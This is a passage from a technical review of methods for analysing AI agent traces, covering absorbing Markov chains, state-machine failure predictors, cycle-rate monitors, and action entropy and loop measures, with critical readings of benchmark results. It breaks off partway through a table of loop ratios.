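An analyst can also use the matrix to find which transition most affects the chance of success. If a change to the harness halved the chance of fatal failure after Work, from 0.1 to 0.05, and those runs went on to Check instead, the chance of success would rise from 0.78 to 0.88. Moving 0.05 in the Check row instead, so that checks succeed with probability 0.55, would raise it only to 0.79. These estimates assume that the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same, so they are best used to choose which change to test.

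Cheung (1980) applied the idea to software in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, calculating a program's reliability from the reliability of its modules and the measured probabilities of moving from one module to another. A program with a known fault can still work well for people who rarely use the faulty part, so reliability depends on the path taken through the modules as well as on the modules themselves. Cheung used the model to find the modules most critical to the system. *The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model that keeps revising its output until a verifier accepts it, with "Verified" as the absorbing state.

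### What the chain adds to a success rate

If an analyst counts transitions from completed runs and doesn't smooth them, $N$ always reproduces the observed success rate and average run length, even when the model is very poor. This is because every visit to an action type either starts a run or results from a transition, so the average numbers of visits in the log already satisfy the equation that defines $N$. The 0.78 is therefore not a forecast that confirms the model.

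The model can still be wrong about *when* runs succeed. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are impossible. After Work, the agent checks with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. The first check succeeds on an easy task, while every check on an impossible task sends the agent back to Work until it fails. The true success rate is 45%, and all the successes happen at step two.

Pooling these runs gives a matrix in which only one check in eleven succeeds, because the impossible tasks produce so many checks. The chain still gives an overall success rate of 45%, but it puts the chance of success by step two at 8%. It also wrongly implies that an agent is as likely to succeed on its next check after ten failed checks as on its first. Conditioning on more past action types wouldn't reveal the error, since every check comes straight after Work in both kinds of task. Real benchmarks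 also mix easy and hard tasks, so the timing of success needs a separate test.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a procedure that builds an absorbing chain from logs and tests whether the logs support it. The procedure first clusters the steps into action types, based either on simple facts, such as the tool and any error code, or on embeddings of the agent's text. It chooses the number of clusters that separates the steps most clearly.

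The procedure then counts transitions, with success and failure as two extra columns, and applies add-one smoothing. For runs that hit a limit, it counts the transitions but records no ending. This avoids counting an interrupted run as a failure, but the estimated chances of ending can be too low if many runs are interrupted.

Two tests determine whether to accept the chain. The AIC comparison checks whether a second-order model would be better. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares two curves, one from the chain and one from the log, of the share of eventual successes that have occurred by each step. It measures the largest gap between the curves and rejects the chain if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

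Both tests are necessary. When *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied them to 15 artificial sets of runs with second-order memory, the timing test rejected none of them and AIC rejected all 15. The timing test could catch the mixture of easy and impossible tasks described above, which AIC would miss. The procedure also accepted all 30 sets that came from a first-order chain. If the runs fail either test, the paper recommends dividing them into more similar groups, changing the labels or using a richer model.

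TraceToChain also calculates a 95% interval for each probability, using two methods. The first combines the observed counts with a Dirichlet prior that gives every transition in a row the same initial weight. The second is bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples runs from the log and re-estimates the matrix. In the paper's data, the two methods give similar intervals, typically about 0.1 wide, but the widest are over 0.3.

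The first method can establish little from the twelve steps of run A. A test followed each of the four edits whose next step is known, but the interval for the probability of a test after an edit still runs from 0.36 to 0.96.

The main evaluation used seven controlled sets of traces, modelled on agent designs such as ReAct and Reflexion. For each set, a known absorbing chain generated 400 runs, with some noise in the description of each step and about 5% of runs cut short. TraceToChain built a chain from 200 of the runs and predicted what share of the other 200 would have succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest error in each set had a median of 0.048 and a maximum of 0.053. All seven chains passed the timing test on the held-out runs.

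These are good results, since with 200 runs a success rate near one half is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. But all the data came from true absorbing chains, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain from noisy records, not that real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes the same distinction.

The procedure has not yet been tested on raw SWE-bench or τ-bench runs. The paper includes examples with action types suited to both benchmarks, such as editing a file or calling a tool, but their transition probabilities are invented. A real test would need logs that describe every step consistently. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard already releases logs, so the harder part is probably agreeing on how to label the steps.

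## Do transitions separate success from failure, or one model from another?

A transition matrix pooled over many runs describes average behaviour. An analyst can see whether the order of actions is related to success by comparing a matrix built from successful runs with one built from failed runs, and can compare models the same way. Cho and colleagues do both, after reducing each of their twelve datasets to a small state machine.

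### From runs to a state machine

A state machine is a set of states with rules about which state can follow which. To build one, Cho and colleagues first arrange the runs in a tree, where runs that begin with the same steps share a branch until they differ. They then merge all points in the tree that end in the same kind of step. For example, a run that goes user, search, edit, search, execute has two separate points for "search" in the tree. Merging them into one state creates a cycle, because search leads to edit and edit leads back to search.

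The finished machine has a starting state and one state for each label, so the 24 labels in the SWE-agent data give 25 states. Across the twelve datasets, the machines have 7 to 43 states. Their arrows are the non-zero cells of the transition matrix, minus the pairs that the analyst drops as too rare. The machine is therefore the matrix drawn as a graph, and like the matrix it uses only the current label to predict the next step. It predicts as well as an ordinary transition matrix with a start symbol, to within 0.0009 bits.

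Merging also lets the machine follow runs that weren't used to build it. Replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the machine has an arrow, was at least 0.997 on held-out runs in every dataset. The machines also rejected at least 99.9% of real runs after their steps were shuffled. This test is easy to pass in the SWE-agent data, because every second step is a reply. Almost any shuffle puts two replies in a row, and the machine has no arrow from one reply to another.

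Replay fitness predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), which makes sense because the machine was built from both failed and successful runs.

### Predicting failure

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues describe each run by how often it visits each state, how long the messages in that state are, how often those messages contain errors, and when the visits occur. They add five measures of how improbable the run's transitions are. They train a classifier on 80% of the runs and compute its AUROC on the other 20%.

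Nine datasets have usable outcome labels. The last two columns of the table give the average number of times a run returns to an earlier state, where the paper reports it.

| Dataset | Kind of work | Runs | AUROC | Returns, successful runs | Returns, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 0.90 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
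| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 0.89 | – | – |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 0.89 | 28.1 | 21.0 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 0.86 | 17.1 | 21.5 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 0.80 | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.78 | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 0.77 | – | – |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 0.70 | 43.6 | 60.7 |

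These AUROCs are high, but they don't show that transitions predict failure. Two of the five strongest predictors on SWE-agent, long edit messages and errors while editing, are measures of message length and error rate, not transitions. The strongest predictor is whether the run reached the submit step.

A separate test on SWE-agent used the same simple classifier with different inputs. The frequency of each label gave an AUROC of 0.694, and the frequency of each pair of neighbouring labels gave 0.698, so knowing the order of neighbouring steps added almost nothing. Summary statistics such as length and entropy gave 0.782, and the per-state features gave 0.813.

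Because replies count as steps here, counting pairs is almost the same as counting single actions, and the comparison did not measure whether an edit led to a test. The result therefore does not show that order is irrelevant in coding.

### Two contrasting cases

Cho and colleagues also built separate machines for successful and failed runs. On SWE-agent, successful runs use 9 of the 25 states and 16 transitions, while failed runs use all 25 states and 60 transitions. Cho and colleagues describe the successful runs as a focused path and the failed runs as chaotic exploration.

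The 16 states that only failed runs visit are rare parsing variants, with labels such as `user:versioneer`. They result from oddities in how the labelling code parsed a tool's output, so they don't represent 16 kinds of bad decision. The failed group is also five times as large (1,666 runs against 334), which gives rare labels more chances to appear. A label that occurs in one run in 500, whatever the outcome, has a 96% chance of appearing among the failed runs but only 49% among the successful ones.

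The overlap is also larger than the description suggests. Cho and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of 0.206, which is the number of shared transitions divided by the number found in either group. Given 16 transitions in successful runs and 60 in failed runs, 13 of the 16 also occur in failed runs.

On τ²-bench, successful and failed runs produce exactly the same structure, and any difference between them lies in how often agents take each transition. Yet telecom, one of the benchmark's three parts, has the highest AUROC in the table.

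Cho and colleagues compared how often each transition from a given state occurs in successful and in failed runs. They then added the differences in frequency to a basic predictor that used only a run's length and entropy.

| Dataset | Structure of the two groups | AUROC, length and entropy | AUROC with state-by-state differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Different | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| τ²-bench airline | Same | 0.625 | 0.777 |
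| τ²-bench retail | Same | 0.596 | 0.660 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Same | 0.725 | 0.857 |

So the differences help where the two structures are identical, but not where they look most different. Part of the gain may come from which tools a run used, because the added features include the success rate of runs that visit each state. Still, which transitions exist is a poor guide to failure. An alarm triggered by "failure-only" states would mostly detect parsing quirks on SWE-agent and would never go off on τ²-bench.

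### A threshold on cycling

A more natural alarm is a high cycle rate. In Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data, 95.6% of runs with a cycle rate above 0.885 failed, and these runs accounted for 45.1% of all failures.

The failures fall into two groups. About 44% are runs stuck in an edit loop, with an average cycle rate of 0.924 and an average length of about 99 steps. The rest have an average cycle rate of 0.755 and an average length of about 29 steps. Nearly all of these submit a wrong answer without getting stuck, so a cycling alarm is of little use for them.

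These averages are consistent with the cycle rate being the share of steps that return to a state already visited. If so, both groups visit about seven states, since $1 - 7/99 \approx 0.93$ and $1 - 7/29 \approx 0.76$. The stuck runs would then have a higher rate mainly because they are longer. A run that visits only seven states passes a cycle rate of 0.885 at step 61, whether or not it is making progress.

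The monitor for unfinished runs uses a lower threshold (0.778) and requires a minimum number of distinct states. On SWE-agent, it goes off 32% of the way through a run on average. It catches 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms are correct.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of the test runs fail. Of 1,000 such runs, 843 fail and the monitor catches 805 of them. If 85.9% of its alarms are right, it raises about 937 alarms, 132 of them false. Only 157 runs succeed, so the monitor would stop about 84% of the runs that would have succeeded. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, is 0.904. Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run scores 0.914.

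A much stricter threshold, 0.957, caught 11.3% of failures in the test with no false alarms. This seems a better setting for stopping runs automatically, though the test included only about 63 successful runs that could have triggered a false alarm.

The monitor works better on the airline tasks, where a flagged run is 1.27 times as likely to fail as an average one. On retail the figure is 0.95, slightly worse than picking runs at random. For WebArena and AgentNet, an alarm for frequent returns would point the wrong way, because successful runs return to earlier states *more* often. An agent browsing a shop has good reason to go back to the results page. (The equal telecom figures in the first table probably reflect much coarser labels, since the same appendix finds only five distinct paths in 1,824 telecom runs.)

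Cho and colleagues also tested how early their features can predict failure. On SWE-agent, the features give an AUROC of 0.656 after a quarter of the run, 0.726 after half and 0.773 at the end. However, the halfway point can't be determined while a run is still going. Cutting each run at half its length also reveals some information about the outcome, because outcome is related to run length and half of a long run is itself long.

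### Hard tasks produce long runs

Failed runs may be long because the agent is floundering or because the task is hard. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated these explanations for coding agents. Across all tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%.

Successful runs were longer than failed ones on 263 (63%) of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Much of the usual link between length and failure therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks. An alarm trained on runs pooled across tasks may learn to recognise hard tasks and interrupt agents that are working through them.

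This comparison holds the task fixed but uses different agents, so the better agents may simply take more steps on every task. Comparing successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task would control for both. *Failure as a Process* (2026) summarises the study, which covered 9,374 runs, as finding that gathering context and validating the work separate success from failure.

### Reads and writes in customer service

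In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench with agents built on two Qwen3 models and sorted the agents' actions into four types. Read looks something up, Write changes the database, Respond sends the customer a message, and Transfer hands the case to a human. They then slid a three-action window along each run and counted the windows that contained each type.

| Windows containing | Airline, correct | Airline, incorrect | Retail, correct | Retail, incorrect |
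|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 86.1% | 64.4% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Write | 15.3% | 38.9% | 49.3% | 43.4% |
| Respond | 58.3% | 61.7% | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| Transfer | 29.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

These are shares of windows, so they exaggerate how common an action is. A single write in the middle of a run falls into three windows. Longer runs also contribute more windows.

In the airline columns, reads are more common in correct runs and writes are more common in failed ones. In the retail columns, the difference in reads is small, and writes are slightly more common in correct runs. The results therefore don't support a general rule that agents succeed when they look things up and fail when they rush to change the database.

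The differences in the table may reflect which tasks weak agents can pass more than how a booking should be handled. In the Transfer row, the sequence read, read, transfer makes up 12.6% of windows in correct airline runs and 1.7% in incorrect ones. τ-bench scores the final database, so if a request should be refused, an agent can pass by looking up the booking and transferring the user without changing anything. Without extra reasoning, the two models solved only 20% and 14% of the airline tasks, and many of those may have been tasks of this kind.

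In both domains, three responses in a row are more than twice as common in incorrect runs than in correct ones (23.6% of windows against 9.1% for the airline, and 8.2% against 3.6% for the shop). Several messages without a lookup or a change may mean the conversation has stalled.

### Checking before acting

The categories that Lu and colleagues derived by having language models read whole runs are closer to what an auditor wants to know. Using their system, AutoTraceGT, they found that successful agents in three kinds of work check something before they commit. In coding, they reproduce the fault with a small program before editing. In web tasks, they confirm that the task is done before declaring it finished. In customer service, they match the customer, the records and the payment details before taking a step they can't undo.

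Lu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts failure from which behaviours are present. A positive coefficient means a behaviour is associated with failure, and a negative one with success.

| Work | Goes with success | Goes with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-agent) | Builds a minimal reproduction after exploring (−1.82) | Uses a sweeping workaround (+4.10) |
| Web (Go-Browse) | Clicks a visible control (−2.59) | Clicks, then finishes without verifying (+3.28) |
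| Customer service (τ-bench) | Acts after consent and reconciling records (−0.99) | Finds a payment error late and escalates (+1.64) |

If the model is logistic, as is usual for a yes/no outcome, a coefficient of −1.82 multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{-1.82}$, or about 0.16. In the web result, a run that clicks and then finishes without verifying has both features, so its coefficients add up to 0.69, which doubles the odds of failure. The added risk comes from not checking what the click did, rather than from clicking itself.

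These coefficients are suggestive at best. The coding model fits 68 predictors to 396 runs, so individual coefficients could change a lot with new data. Lu and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. Some categories also nearly describe the failure itself, such as when an agent finds a payment error too late.

The prediction test is stricter because the categories came only from training runs and the labelling model saw only the first half of each run. With GPT-5-mini, the categories gave an AUROC of 0.770 for coding, 0.751 for the web and 0.624 for customer service. But grouping runs by text similarity, without behavioural categories, gave almost the same score for coding (0.767), so the coding result doesn't show that checking is what matters. The web result is better evidence, because text similarity gave only 0.620.

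A transition matrix would miss the link between a reproduction at step 5 and the edit it prepares for at step 20. An auditor could instead label each edit by whether a reproduction came at any earlier step.

### One machine for four models

If transitions reflect how an agent works, different models should produce different transitions. In the τ²-bench data, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same tasks with the same tools. Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' runs, and it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

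The perfect score is weak evidence, because the machine was built from all four models' runs and so contains nearly every transition that any of them uses. Building the machine from one model's runs and replaying another's is a better test, and it gives an average fitness of 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The models therefore share most of their transitions, but the harness requires some of them, such as a tool's reply after every tool call.

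A more basic problem is that the experiment never varies the harness. All four models had the same tools, policy and tasks, so the results can show that switching among these four models makes little difference to which transitions occur, but not whether the similarity comes from the harness, the tasks or the policy.

The models differ more in how they fail. A failure predictor trained and tested on the same model has an average AUROC of 0.877, which drops to 0.786 when the test runs come from another model. The cross-model AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.99 across individual pairs, though some of that range is noise because the airline test sets contain only about 40 runs per model. An auditor who applies a failure predictor to a new model needs to test it again.

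### The task leaves a bigger mark than the model

Dar's study of security warnings compares the effects of task and model directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 judged the same warnings in the same harness, with at most 20 steps each. Dar counted how often each run showed each behaviour and compared the counts by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

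Suppose two runs both read the flagged code three times, trace data twice and search twice, but end with different kinds of conclusion. Their counts are (3, 2, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 0, 1), and their similarity is 17/18, or 0.94, on a scale from 0 for runs with no behaviour in common to 1 for runs with identical counts.

| Runs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two models, same warning | 0.58 |
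| One model, two warnings | 0.29 |
| Unrelated runs | 0.23 |

Similarity is 0.35 higher between runs on the same warning than between unrelated runs, but only 0.06 higher between runs by the same model. Part of the warning's effect comes from the labels, because some of them record whether the agent was looking at a test file, a template or a configuration file. Two agents that investigate a warning in a test file will share that label even if they otherwise behave differently.

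The table doesn't compare two runs of the same model on the same warning, because the study has roughly one run per model and warning. If two such runs scored 0.60, the four models would be nearly interchangeable as investigators, whereas a score of 0.90 would mean the choice of model matters a good deal.

Some transitions do differ between models. After a failed tool call, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually adjust the same call (55% and 62% of the time), while DeepSeek R1 usually switches to another tool (60%). Claude and DeepSeek often consult a list of vulnerability patterns just before they conclude, which the Gemini models rarely do.

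### Same investigation, opposite verdict

The most troubling result for anyone who audits actions is Dar's finding that pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar (95% interval 0.009 to 0.034) than pairs that reached the same verdict. By comparison, one different step out of eight lowered the similarity by 0.06 in the worked example above.

In one case, Claude and DeepSeek assessed a warning about a software container's configuration. They read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one concluded that an unrestricted database volume was a vulnerability and the other called the warning a false alarm.

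This result holds even if the benchmark's answers are unreliable, because a warning is either real or false, so when two models disagree, one of them must be wrong. Some of the answers probably are unreliable. All four models were marked wrong on the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent, and 265 of the 574 come from one project whose answers look doubtful.

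Dar concludes that the errors lie in the judgement, not the investigation. This is clearly right for the container case but a little too strong for the average pair, because two agents with similar counts may have read different lines, or both may have skipped the same necessary check. A more thorough argument may also help. Among sampled verdicts of "vulnerable", those that showed how an attacker could reach the code were right 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the others.

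Even so, an audit of the action sequence would give the two container runs the same score, because both agents worked in an orderly way and looked at relevant evidence. To tell which agent was right, an auditor has to examine how each one got from the evidence to its conclusion, and the only action that step produces is the verdict.

### Which comparisons support a claim about a model

Agents on public leaderboards often differ in both model and harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that comparing such agents can't isolate the cause of a difference in behaviour. Harnesses vary widely. For example, Aider gives the model no tools to call, while SWE-agent gives it 35.

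| Held fixed | Varied | A difference can be due to |
|---|---|---|
| Task and harness | Model | The model, in that harness |
| Task and model | Harness | The harness, for that model |
| Model and harness | Task | The task |
| Task | Model and harness | Either one, or the combination |

Dar's results on failed tool calls are of the first kind, as is a comparison in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which ran successive models in one generic harness. GPT-5.4 used an average of 24.4 tool operations, and GPT-5.6 Sol used 12.8. The newer model also made 72.1% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts, and an analyst who labels steps by tool name would not count these as edits. Both models ran at medium reasoning effort, a setting that also has to match when comparing models.

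Two studies of the second kind show how much a harness can affect an agent's actions and failures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require research with tools. On questions of middle difficulty, the average run took 22.0 actions in a harness that reacts to each result, and 8.8 and 6.4 in two more structured ones. Every model used fewer actions in the third harness than in the first. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), two models attempted 50 tasks in three harnesses, and each harness had its own typical pattern of failures with both models. Someone who tested only one model in one harness would probably have attributed that pattern to the model.

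Models may still be identifiable from their behavior. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to identify the model behind a coding agent, cites evidence that patterns of procedure carry a usable signal, even though the same model behaves quite differently in different harnesses. Its own method excludes harness labels from the fingerprint to avoid confusing the harness with the model.

Even a clean comparison may hold only for the harness in which it was made. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking rules in five harnesses. One Qwen model ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% correct) and last when it had to find the policy by searching (82.1%). The exact ranks are uncertain because the intervals for neighbouring models overlap, and the study measured outcomes rather than action sequences. But a habit such as testing after every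 edit could easily depend on the harness too. Before calling such a habit a trait of the model, an auditor should look for it in at least one other harness and run each task several times to see how much the model's behaviour varies between runs.

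## What do action diversity and repetition measure?

Action diversity measures how widely an agent spreads its steps over the available actions, and repetition measures how often it repeats itself. Both depend little or not at all on the order of the steps. They take little computation but are easy to misread.

### Action entropy

Action entropy measures how widely a run's actions are spread across the action types. It applies the entropy formula from the first section to $p(a)$, the share of steps of type $a$. Runs A and B, the invented runs used earlier to build transition matrices, both score $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, because each contains equal numbers of reads, edits and tests. Shuffling their steps would not change the score.

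The length of a run also limits its entropy. A run of $T$ steps can have at most $\log_2 T$ bits, which it reaches when every step has a different type. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, computed action entropy for four artificial agents with 18 runs each.

| Agent | Average steps | Action entropy (bits) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 2.00 | 1.000 | 39% |
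| Searches, then answers | 3.22 | 1.780 | 72% |
| Searches and runs code | 4.11 | 2.248 | 61% |
| Plans, then executes | 4.89 | 2.795 | 78% |

Entropy rises with length throughout the table, but success does not. The last entropy figure must come from pooling all 18 runs, because runs that average 4.89 steps can't have a mean entropy above $\log_2 4.89$, or 2.29 bits. Pooling mixes the variety within each run with the differences between tasks.

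The labels can also determine the result. Arigbabu built two versions of a real agent that writes study plans, each with a different model and software kit. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.322 bits, or $\log_2 5$, because both logs went through the same template of five steps, each with its own type. Arigbabu rightly does not conclude that the two versions behaved identically.

### Three kinds of diversity

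"Diversity" can refer to at least three quantities, and they can disagree about the same agent.

| Diversity across | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The steps of one run | $H_A = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$ | How evenly did the agent spread its steps over the action types? |
| Repeated choices in one state | $D(s) = 1 - \sum_u p(u \mid s)^2$ | Would the agent do the same thing if it faced this situation again? |
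| The transitions out of each action | $H(P) = -\sum_a \pi_a \sum_b P_{ab} \log_2 P_{ab}$ | How open is the next step once the current one is known? |

An agent that always performs the same ten distinct actions in the same order has an action entropy of 3.32 bits but scores zero on the other two measures.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training agents, defines the second measure, $D(s)$, as the chance that two independent choices of action in state $s$ differ. Suppose that after a failed test an agent reads a file 80% of the time and makes an edit 20% of the time. Two choices agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so $D(s)$ is 0.32. An ordinary log rarely contains enough data to estimate $D(s)$, because a run passes through most states only once. The analyst has to restore the state, including everything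 the agent has seen so far, and sample the next action many times.

*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the third measure. $P_{ab}$ is the probability that action $b$ follows action $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of steps that $a$ would take up if the chain ran forever. The formula resembles conditional entropy, but Yin and colleagues first merge consecutive steps of the same type. Run A then becomes R E T E T E T E T, in which every type has only one successor, so $H(P)$ is zero. Run B becomes R E T R T E R T E T, in which each type is followed twice by one type and once by another, so $H(P)$ is 0.92 bits.

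So transition diversity distinguishes between two runs that action entropy cannot tell apart. Its weakness is that the long-run shares give no weight to a stage the agent never returns to, such as the reading at the start of run A.

### Neither high nor low is good in itself

Arigbabu describes three agents that all answer a question correctly. One searches once, another searches repeatedly, and the third answers from memory without checking. The first and third both have low tool diversity, but only the first has evidence for its answer. Low action entropy may come from a focused procedure or rigidity, and high entropy may come from useful exploration or indecision.

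For this reason, Arigbabu treats entropy as a description, not a score. It is probably most useful for detecting change. If an agent normally uses one retrieval tool for a type of task and suddenly starts spreading its calls over several, someone should read the logs.

The same holds for single steps. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a step with high entropy can be safe, and an agent can be confidently wrong at a step with low entropy. When several actions are equally good, variety among them does no harm. Adding up the entropies of all the steps doesn't estimate the run's chance of success either.

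In *Tri-Info* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failure, action entropy falls sharply when a robot freezes and rises sharply when it drifts. An alarm with only a lower or only an upper threshold would miss one of these failures. Robots can also fail through a "phantom grasp", in which the robot keeps moving but its actions no longer respond to what it observes. To catch such cases, *Tri-Info* also measures how well the previous action predicts the next one and how strongly actions depend on observed changes.

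A single figure for the whole run doesn't show changes over time. Arigbabu suggests that a good agent often explores broadly at first and narrows down as evidence comes in. Run A appears to do the opposite, since its first four steps have an entropy of zero and its last eight have 1 bit. But those first four steps are all labeled "read", so their entropy is zero even if they opened four different files, which would be the broad exploration Arigbabu describes.

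### Diversity and efficiency in reasoning about code

Yin and colleagues tested whether transition diversity is related to efficiency. They studied the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so their results apply to tool calls only by analogy. They analyzed 3,376 reasoning traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model distilled from it. The four tasks were writing code, predicting a program's output, debugging, and translating code into another language. Language models divided each trace into steps and gave each step one of eight labels, such as recalling knowledge, designing a solution, planning the implementation, or verifying.

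The larger model's transition diversity was lowest when it predicted a program's output, at 1.690 bits. The maximum is $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits, because merging leaves seven possible successors. The smaller model's traces were longer on every task, by 7.6% for translation and by 133.1% for output prediction. Its transition diversity was equal or higher, especially for output prediction and debugging. Wandering and inefficiency therefore went together here. But this compares only two related models, and the smaller one may simply be less capable, which would explain both.

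The specific steps the models alternated between are more informative. Yin and colleagues had three language models judge whether each trace was valid, meaning that it was consistent and made coherent progress, and people settled the doubtful cases. In the smaller model's code-writing traces, the sequence verify, plan, verify occurred in 46.6% of the valid traces and 19.6% of the invalid ones. Alternation between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution occurred in 15.9% of the valid traces and 56.4% of the invalid ones.

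The invalid traces were about 70% longer, which gives any pattern more chances to appear. Length might therefore explain part of the second difference, but it would tend to shrink the first. Both patterns alternate between two kinds of step, so transition diversity can't distinguish them. The important difference is whether the model keeps returning to a check.

Yin and colleagues then used the unproductive patterns to cut reasoning short. This reduced token use by 30–69% in three models and lowered accuracy by 1.2–7.4 percentage points. They compared this only with letting the model finish, so a plain length limit might have worked as well.

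### Counting repeats

The simplest measure of repetition is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distinct actions}}{\text{all actions}}$$

This measure is useless when calculated on action types. Runs A and B both score $1 - 3/12 = 0.75$, and the score rises with a run's length whether or not the agent makes progress, as the cycle rate in the previous section does. The analyst should instead compare complete actions, including the file, command or search term.

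Even then, a repeat may be the best step in the run. In the username run from the first section, step 7 repeats the check from step 4 to confirm the repair, and also runs the existing tests. If the analyst splits step 7 into two actions, the run has nine actions, eight of them distinct, and the repeated check alone gives it a repetition rate of 0.11.

Differences in the simple rate can also be too small to explain much. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of one web agent's actions were repeats, compared with 19% for an agent that plans the whole task in advance. The second agent took more steps, and its failures seem to come more from irrelevant steps than from retries. The harness stopped either agent when it repeated an action more than three times on the same observation, so these rates exclude any longer loops that would have followed.

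Other studies look for repeated sequences. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tries to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. The study counts any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. The larger the share of trials with such a sequence, the lower the success rate (a correlation of −0.69). In software engineering, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) likewise links repeated consecutive actions to failure, and finds that switching to a different kind of action was more common in successful runs. But the Lockbox rule, applied to the action types in run A, would flag the last eight steps because the sequence edit, test, edit, test occurs twice.

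### When is an edit-test cycle a loop?

Suppose two agents each alternate between editing and testing four times. The first makes a different edit each time, and the number of failing tests falls from seven to four, then two, then zero. The second changes a line, sees a test fail, restores the line, sees a different test fail, and then repeats these four steps. Their sequences of action types are identical, so their action entropies and transition matrices are too, even though only the first agent is making progress.

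On complete actions, the simple repetition rate is 0.375 for the first agent and 0.625 for the second. The difference is in the right direction, but the first agent's test reruns after each edit still count as three repeats. To avoid counting them, an analyst needs to know what each action returned or what state the project was in.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a looping action if the agent made exactly the same tool call earlier in the run and received exactly the same reply. By this rule, the first agent has no looping actions, since its edits and test results all differ. The second agent has four, because every step from the fifth on repeats an earlier call and its reply.

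*TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve over the course of a run, uses the state instead. Its rule requires the agent to return to an earlier state and then immediately go through the same cycle again. The two rules disagree in some ordinary cases:

| What the agent does | Simple rate | Same call and reply | Same state and cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a failing test three times in a row without an edit | Repeats | Loop | Loop |
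| Runs the same test after each edit, with new results | Repeats | No loop | No loop |
| Runs a passing test again after an unrelated edit | Repeat | Loop | No loop |
| Repeats a search after other work, with the same result | Repeat | Loop | Usually no loop |

Chen and colleagues describe a looping action as one that adds no new information. That description is wrong in the third case, where the agent learns that its edit broke nothing. The state rule gets this case right because the edit changed the project. It is too lenient in the fourth case, at least if nothing relevant to the search has changed. Only the first three columns can be filled in from a coding agent I/O log that records calls and replies but not the files.

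### A loop ratio based on states

In *TIDE*, a cycle is a sequence of actions that leaves a state and returns to it without visiting any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one just before it, and the loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to loops. The first pass through a cycle is not treated as a fault, because the agent may be exploring. If an agent walks into the same wall five times in a row in a 12-step run, the last four attempts are loops and the loop ratio is 4/12, or 0.33.

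The paper is less clear about longer cycles. For example, an agent might move left and then right three times and do nothing else. The written description suggests that the last four of these six moves are redundant, a ratio of 0.67. The formula also counts the overlapping cycles that start one step later, giving a ratio of 1. The printed pseudocode gives zero because it stores only the most recent cycle, and every new step completes another one. If the code behind the results works like the pseudocode, the published ratios include only actions that repeatedly change nothing.

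*TIDE* covers 17 models in five text environments: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole), Sudoku, AlfWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). The loop ratios, in percent, range from zero to 63.3. These are eight of the models:

| Model | AlfWorld | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.4 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
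| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 36.7 |
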